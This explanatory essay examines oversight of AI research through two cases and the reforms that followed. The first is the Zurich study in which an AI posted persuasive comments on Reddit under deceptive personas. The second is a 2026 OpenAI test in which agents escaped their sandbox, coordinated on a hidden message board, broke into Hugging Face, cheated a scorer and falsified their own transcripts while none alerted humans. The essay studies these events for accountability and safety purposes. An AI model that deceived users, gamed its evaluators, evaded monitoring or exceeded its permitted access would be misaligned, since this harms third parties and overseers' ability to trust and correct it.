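Prior review and later sanctions were both inadequate in one AI study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For some posts, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the reply to that person. The system wrote 16 possible replies, had another model compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. The AI played characters including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed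 examined 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal or professional identity in 43% of them.

#### What the ethics committee knew

A faculty ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025). The application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, one of which would use chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules.

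The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the committee had identified the two main problems about seven months before the experiment began. But its recommendations were not legally binding, whereas an American IRB could have refused approval. Dyck and Allen want most boards to be advisory like this one, but here the researchers broke the forum's rules because they thought the subject was important enough.

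The researchers described the advice differently. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. The phrase "as much as possible" leaves room for that reading, but the advice to comply fully with the platform's rules does not.

The experiment also changed after the review. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) say the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers had mentioned a provision that let them apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each.

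No committee reading the original plan could have caught a later change, but an auditor with access to the logs might have. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that profiled users. The instructions falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent". An auditor who read them in the first week could have stopped the experiment after a few dozen comments.

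It is less clear which institution would have audited the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the study only afterwards. The university also says that nobody working or studying there was involved while the experiment ran, and that the researchers were responsible for it. A random audit of the university's current projects could therefore have missed this one.

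#### How the users found out

The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. The researchers carried on with the other 13. Reddit later told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. But it was looking for fake accounts and did not know that these belonged to a study.

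The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, as they had planned. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling users on 26 April. A user who had argued with the AI in November might have found out five months later. If the researchers had chosen to say nothing, users might never have known.

#### What happened to the researchers

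The principal investigator received a formal warning, which can't have mattered much if that was the person who had already left. The committee told the moderators that it had no legal power to prevent publication. The university also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because it considered them important and the risks to users minimal.

Others saw more harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, thought the study had harmed the forum itself, because users could no longer be confident that they were arguing with people. A warning to one researcher does not restore that confidence.

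Public anger had more effect than the university's warning. Within days of the moderators' announcement, Reddit had banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers had decided not to publish. They also apologised and promised to permanently stop using the data. Losing a publication is a real penalty for an academic, and the moderators had asked for it partly to discourage others. But it depended on public outrage, which a secret experiment on a duller subject might not have provoked. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

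Despite the researchers' decision, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI's comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed then analysed. Their study was exempt from IRB review because it dealt with posts that no human had written.

The researchers had defended the secrecy by arguing that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. In a later experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants gave informed consent at the start and were told that they might see persuasive material. The research team also built a system that immediately alerted them to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in. Yale and Columbia both judged the study exempt. Its participants may have been more guarded than the Reddit users, so it could not reproduce the Zurich conditions exactly.

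## The July 2026 OpenAI experiment that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. An agent here is a copy of a language model that works through a task on its own by running commands on a computer. OpenAI took more than a week to find out about the break-in, whereas the Zurich researchers knew that their AI was posting on Reddit.

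OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's technical report describes the testing as routine. The company had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to see everything the models could do. It relied instead on a sealed environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

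The experiment needed no IRB review because it had no human subjects. Most of the agents that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### From the first warning to disclosure

In mid-May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, turning it into an unauthorised message board. Later that month, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

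| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | About 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym and the board, but they let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the package service fails | 6 before |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume | 4 before |
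| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, using login credentials they found on 10 July | 0–2 after |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
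| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion long before OpenAI did. When it published its *Security incident disclosure*, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked it, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

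OpenAI therefore took eight or nine days to detect the intrusion, and Hugging Face took about two. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers, so even a daily audit could have come too late.

OpenAI discovered the earlier violations much sooner. By 27 June its on-call staff knew that agents in the test were using a message board. They could have recommended stopping the run, but advised that this was unnecessary. The most damaging delay was between knowing about the problem and acting on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them.

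The information also did not reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and other staff had connected it to the test in June.

OpenAI acted faster on 19 July, but about five and a half hours still passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. In that time, agents extended their control over OpenAI's own servers.

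### What three investigators established in six days

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on site over three visits between late July and mid-August. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

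They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some acted as coordinators and gave the others assignments. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but only a few declined to join. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. OpenAI therefore could not have opened a for-cause audit in response to a complaint from the agents.

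The three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of words long, and the investigators could not have covered them all without AI. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only part of it. They caught it overlooking a large amount of data in one case and playing down an agent's deception in another. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

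#### How a random sample exposed missing records

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By the end of the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript they had. A more careful search by OpenAI later found six.

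For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the enlarged set. Up to about 5% of all the messages could still have come from agents outside it.

This random sampling took little effort and was effective. It showed that the first selection was badly incomplete, though it could not show what the missing agents had done. The extra transcripts also changed the findings considerably. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

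### Agents that expected an audit

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would audit every transcript afterward and fail any agent that had cheated.

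This expectation did not stop the agents from cheating. They put most of their effort into fooling the scorer, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR used AI to analyze 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

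Becker's deterrence condition helps to explain why the expected audit did not deter cheating. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it was honest or the scorer caught it cheating, so even certain detection gave it no reason to stop. The biologist whose whole project is prohibited faces a milder version of this problem. OpenAI says it now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

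#### The falsified transcripts

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had changed what the record showed. A transcript might list one command when the computer had run another, or show output that the listed command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment like this one. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful falsification might leave no trace, and their search had missed some of the obvious cases. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely thought about human investigators.

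OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR says that the falsified output appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report makes this clear, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, which the agents did not seem to be falsifying. An agent that planned a fake result usually said so there. The reasoning served as a second record, although the same agent had written it. Hugging Face's logs were more independent because a different company kept them. OpenAI compared its own records with Hugging Face's and found that its agents had held the same credentials that Hugging Face had cancelled.

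### Limits that OpenAI set

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the warnings in May, the events of 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. The investigators therefore could not examine why OpenAI had taken so long to act. They also could not run experiments on the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning.

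OpenAI gave reasons for several of these limits. It chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator control of the package service that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It had cut off access to the research model after the incident, even for its own researchers. When the investigators asked in early August for a fuller set of records, OpenAI said assembling it would take much longer, but two weeks later it provided most of what they wanted.

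Each of these reasons is plausible, but together the limits let OpenAI decide which questions outsiders could answer. Jackson and Ford credit the company for inviting outsiders in, but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Cotra, one of the three, has said that outside investigations should not depend on a company volunteering.

METR was more complimentary, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and praising OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor that depends on companies' invitations has an incentive to soften its criticism.

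Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. METR says OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that other methods would fail.

### What the logs made possible

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The company identified and replaced the credentials the intruder had accessed, closed the flaws and reported the attack to law enforcement. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. METR's team had a similar problem until OpenAI removed the restrictions for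 them.

OpenAI used its records to tell Hugging Face who the intruder was, remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and report new flaws to the maker of the package service. The records also changed OpenAI's view of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later understood that models had turned to forbidden methods when their tasks were too hard. Fixing the servers alone would not have changed that behavior.

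None of this prevented or fully reversed the intrusion. Agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had used this incident to improve its monitors, so the test was easier than detecting an unfamiliar problem. An alert also helps only if someone responds to it, and the alert on 27 June did not stop the run.

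#### Whether sampling would have worked in time

Suppose OpenAI had asked an auditor to read randomly chosen transcripts during the test. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, but METR says there were at least tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that eventually used the board made up 4%. A random sample of 100 agents would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

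However, the auditor needed to find the board before the attack. Six hours after the board's first message, on the night of 8 July, only 76 agents had posted there. A sample of 100 would have had about a 22% chance of including one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have had to read nearly 1,200 very long transcripts, and would then have had about two days to get the test stopped. People cannot read that quickly, so this kind of check would have to be largely automatic. If software can read 1,200 transcripts overnight, there is little reason to sample instead of having it read them all.

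### What a reviewer could have foreseen in June

A reviewer who saw only the plan might well have approved it. The plan described a routine test in an isolated environment that OpenAI had already checked. The reviewer could not have known about flaws in the package service that its maker had not discovered. There was also no precedent for hundreds of agents attacking another company together, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind.

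The reviewer would have learned much more from the records of earlier runs. By the end of May, agents had communicated without permission, reached the internet and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but Hugging Face, the eventual target, already appeared in the logs. The test's creators had also warned that some tasks might be impossible. Because the model was very persistent and its usual safeguards were turned off, a careful reviewer would have had good reason to expect cheating, though probably not on this scale.

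She could then have set some conditions that were fairly easy to meet. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests, so she could have required the same monitoring. She could also have made OpenAI remove the shared package service or start with far fewer agents, and named someone responsible for stopping the test if agents got out.

Keeping all the normal safeguards would have been harder to justify, because OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do without them. But some might have been compatible with the test. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

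OpenAI did give a form of prior approval. METR reports that on 7 July, after the package service had failed, the company approved restarting the experiments. By then staff had found and fixed the flaw that gave agents administrator control, but the leaders handling the incident did not know what the message board meant. Agents regained internet access early on 8 July.

Prior review of the plan alone would therefore probably not have prevented the intrusion. A reviewer with the May and June records and the power to refuse probably could have prevented it, or at least made it much smaller. She would have relied on a retrospective audit of the earlier runs to decide whether the next one could begin.

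### Stopping at the first warning

If OpenAI had stopped in late May and closed the message board, it might have protected Hugging Face and also changed the model. According to Willison, training of the persistent model began on 11 June. OpenAI says that agents could use the board and reach the internet during this training, and that the training rewarded some of the cheating. Closing the board first would have removed one opportunity for the model to learn these habits, but perhaps not all of them, since OpenAI found that agents had also improvised other ways to communicate.

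Stopping the tests on 27 June would have been too late for that, but still two weeks before the intrusion. It would have helped only if the stop had lasted until someone understood why the agents were attacking the service. OpenAI did stop the tests in early July, but it restarted them within days, after repairing the flaw it knew about.

A few weeks' delay to tests of a model that OpenAI never intended to release looks small compared with what followed. The company stopped all work on that model, paused an important stage of training for its newest models, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind of training.

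That comparison relies on hindsight. OpenAI says models often cheat in training and that it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has found, so a rule that stopped work at every sign of cheating would stop a lot of harmless research. The company has since chosen a narrower rule that staff should pause the work after a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

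Whether to stop at a less serious warning depends partly on how often such warnings lead to real harm, and nobody has published that rate. Suppose stopping would set OpenAI back two weeks and a breach would delay its training by 12 weeks. Considering only its own schedule, the company should stop if more than one warning in six would otherwise lead to a breach. Counting the harm to Hugging Face would justify stopping at lower odds, but Hugging Face had no part in the decision.

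## Logs, outside examiners and incident reports at AI companies

The investigators of the July break-in spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records the company gave them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" in a September 2026 essay, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise that month.

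Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside a company long before the public can use it. And much depends on things that a test of the model cannot measure, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings.

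### METR's staff at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

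METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

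Earlier terms gave companies much more control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and much unpublished information, but they decided which of that information METR could make public.

Two more of METR's reviews show how redaction works in practice. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

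In the second, much deeper review, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

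The difference probably comes more from what the reviewers saw than from their contracts. An evaluator who spends eleven weeks with internal data learns many more secrets than one who reads a single report, so deeper access may leave more of the evidence unpublished. Anthropic's reason is also fair, since some of the details might help competitors build dangerous models sooner.

METR could still publish its main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers have to take much of the supporting evidence on trust, although METR lists the important evidence it had to leave out.

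METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In August the public report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. The private report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

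The exact figure matters because Anthropic uses early-warning thresholds to decide when risks need more attention. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed such a threshold. Someone with only the public report could hardly have reached that view.

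Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and its offices are in a research centre that also hosts employees of AI labs. METR itself discloses these ties. The doctors who audited one another's hospitals in the cancer network had a similar problem. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold suggests that it is willing to contradict the company, at least when the point at issue does not force the company to stop anything.

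Anthropic has also signed up SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Under its criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture will find it hard to seem independent of a partner in a programme that size. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

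### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and the monitoring records. METR will set its own priorities within the run, but it agreed with OpenAI beforehand on which run to examine.

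Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

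Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that her team ignored an alert, Apollo can investigate, but it may not be able to report the remark itself. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that exists only inside the company, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. An unreleased model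 drove most of the July attack, so the public would learn nothing from Transluce about that kind of model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the complete report.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings as it goes, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

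| Evaluator | Who chooses what to examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with access close to an employee's | Redactions in preset categories, no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run, and METR chooses within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims, using models and data that OpenAI selects | Redactions of confidential information, and staff remarks need confirmation |
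| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on further access | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

The announced terms of these arrangements don't let an evaluator fine the company or stop an experiment. The main sanction is publicity, which did more than the university's warning to punish the Zurich researchers. Publicity works less well if the company can remove or delay the most striking evidence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

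The assessors say they have less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other safety researchers were also disappointed. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme breaks the promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

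### One chosen run and the runs nobody examines

Choosing the largest training run is a reasonable way to weight sampling by risk, since a serious problem there could affect OpenAI's most capable models. But everyone involved can know in advance which run METR will examine, and findings from that run cannot show how common a problem is elsewhere.

Suppose a company does 40 training runs in a year and outside examiners audit only the largest. The audit rate is 2.5% overall, but 100% for that run and zero for the other 39. If the examiners also audited four of the 39 at random, each of those runs would have about a 10% chance of being audited, so no team could be sure of avoiding an audit.

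Neither company has announced a scheme for randomly sampling from all the experiments it runs. METR's team at Anthropic might have enough access to try this if Anthropic can give it a complete list of experiments.

### Software that monitors training

OpenAI also uses software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs. Software that checks every transcript avoids the problem of small samples and can shorten the delay in detecting problems from months to perhaps minutes.

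An AI company decides which of its runs to monitor, what the monitoring software checks for and how much the public learns about the alerts. In October, METR reported that a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had revealed several new weaknesses.

EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time). The National Research Council proposed a similar one-week wait for surveys, though it expected most of the forms to go unread during that week. Anthropic's wait will help only if someone tests the model during those two weeks.

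### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) set out a more ambitious scheme. It defines frontier AI auditing as a rigorous process in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information check a company's claims about safety and security, and assess its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

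Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

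Auditors take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can do this yet, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI probably falls short of AAL-2, because OpenAI controls which models and tests Transluce can see.

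An audit of an AI company can go out of date within days if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically if any condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically assess safety culture and other things that change slowly, return after a serious incident or a new release, and use software to monitor whatever changes quickly. METR's November review concerned models from July, so its readers learned about a risk that Anthropic had been running almost four months earlier.

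The proposal would also protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties, stopping companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. A body modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies would audit the auditors. To encourage companies to take part, governments could require audits before buying AI. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the proposal. Those organisations would probably gain from more auditing, but its rules would also constrain them.

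#### What an auditor would check against

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July break-in, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. An auditor needs a rule or a clear claim to compare with the evidence. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on safety tests don't prove that it won't, because training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

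Two competent examiners of an AI company might disagree about what to look for, which is harder to define than a signed consent form. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to confirm or refute and report on publicly. Its four claims about OpenAI follow this approach.

One clear transcript would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but confirming that claim is far harder. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three. If the company produces 10 million transcripts a year, up to 10,000 could contain an attempt, or more if some attempts are too subtle for a reader to recognise. An auditor could test the more modest claim that attempts occur in fewer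 than one transcript in a thousand.

### Internal audit departments

Large companies in many industries also have their own auditors. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett argues that AI developers should too. An internal audit department checks whether the company's risk management works. It reports to the board of directors instead of the managers whose work it examines, and employees can also take concerns to it.

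Internal auditors would have some practical advantages over outside examiners. They already work under the company's confidentiality rules, so nobody has to negotiate redactions before the board reads their report. They could also pick experiments to audit at random throughout the year, without waiting for a new contract. Before the July break-in, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders handling a related incident did not. An auditor with access to both groups might have put the facts together.

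Schuett accepts that senior managers can capture an internal audit department and that having one adds friction. The public also learns nothing from the department's work unless the company chooses to publish the findings. An internal department might therefore be most useful alongside outside evaluators, who could ask the board for the department's reports and check whether managers acted on them.

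### Legal duties to report incidents

California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some incidents, whether or not they have invited outside evaluators. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

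Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophe. One kind can occur without anyone being hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents deceived a scorer and injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether a similar incident would qualify.

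SB 53 covers some research done before a model is released. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, so this is self-reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

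The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that plans to release a model must still assess its risks, which involves some checking during development. The Act seems to place far fewer requirements on an experimental model that a company never means to release.

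| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

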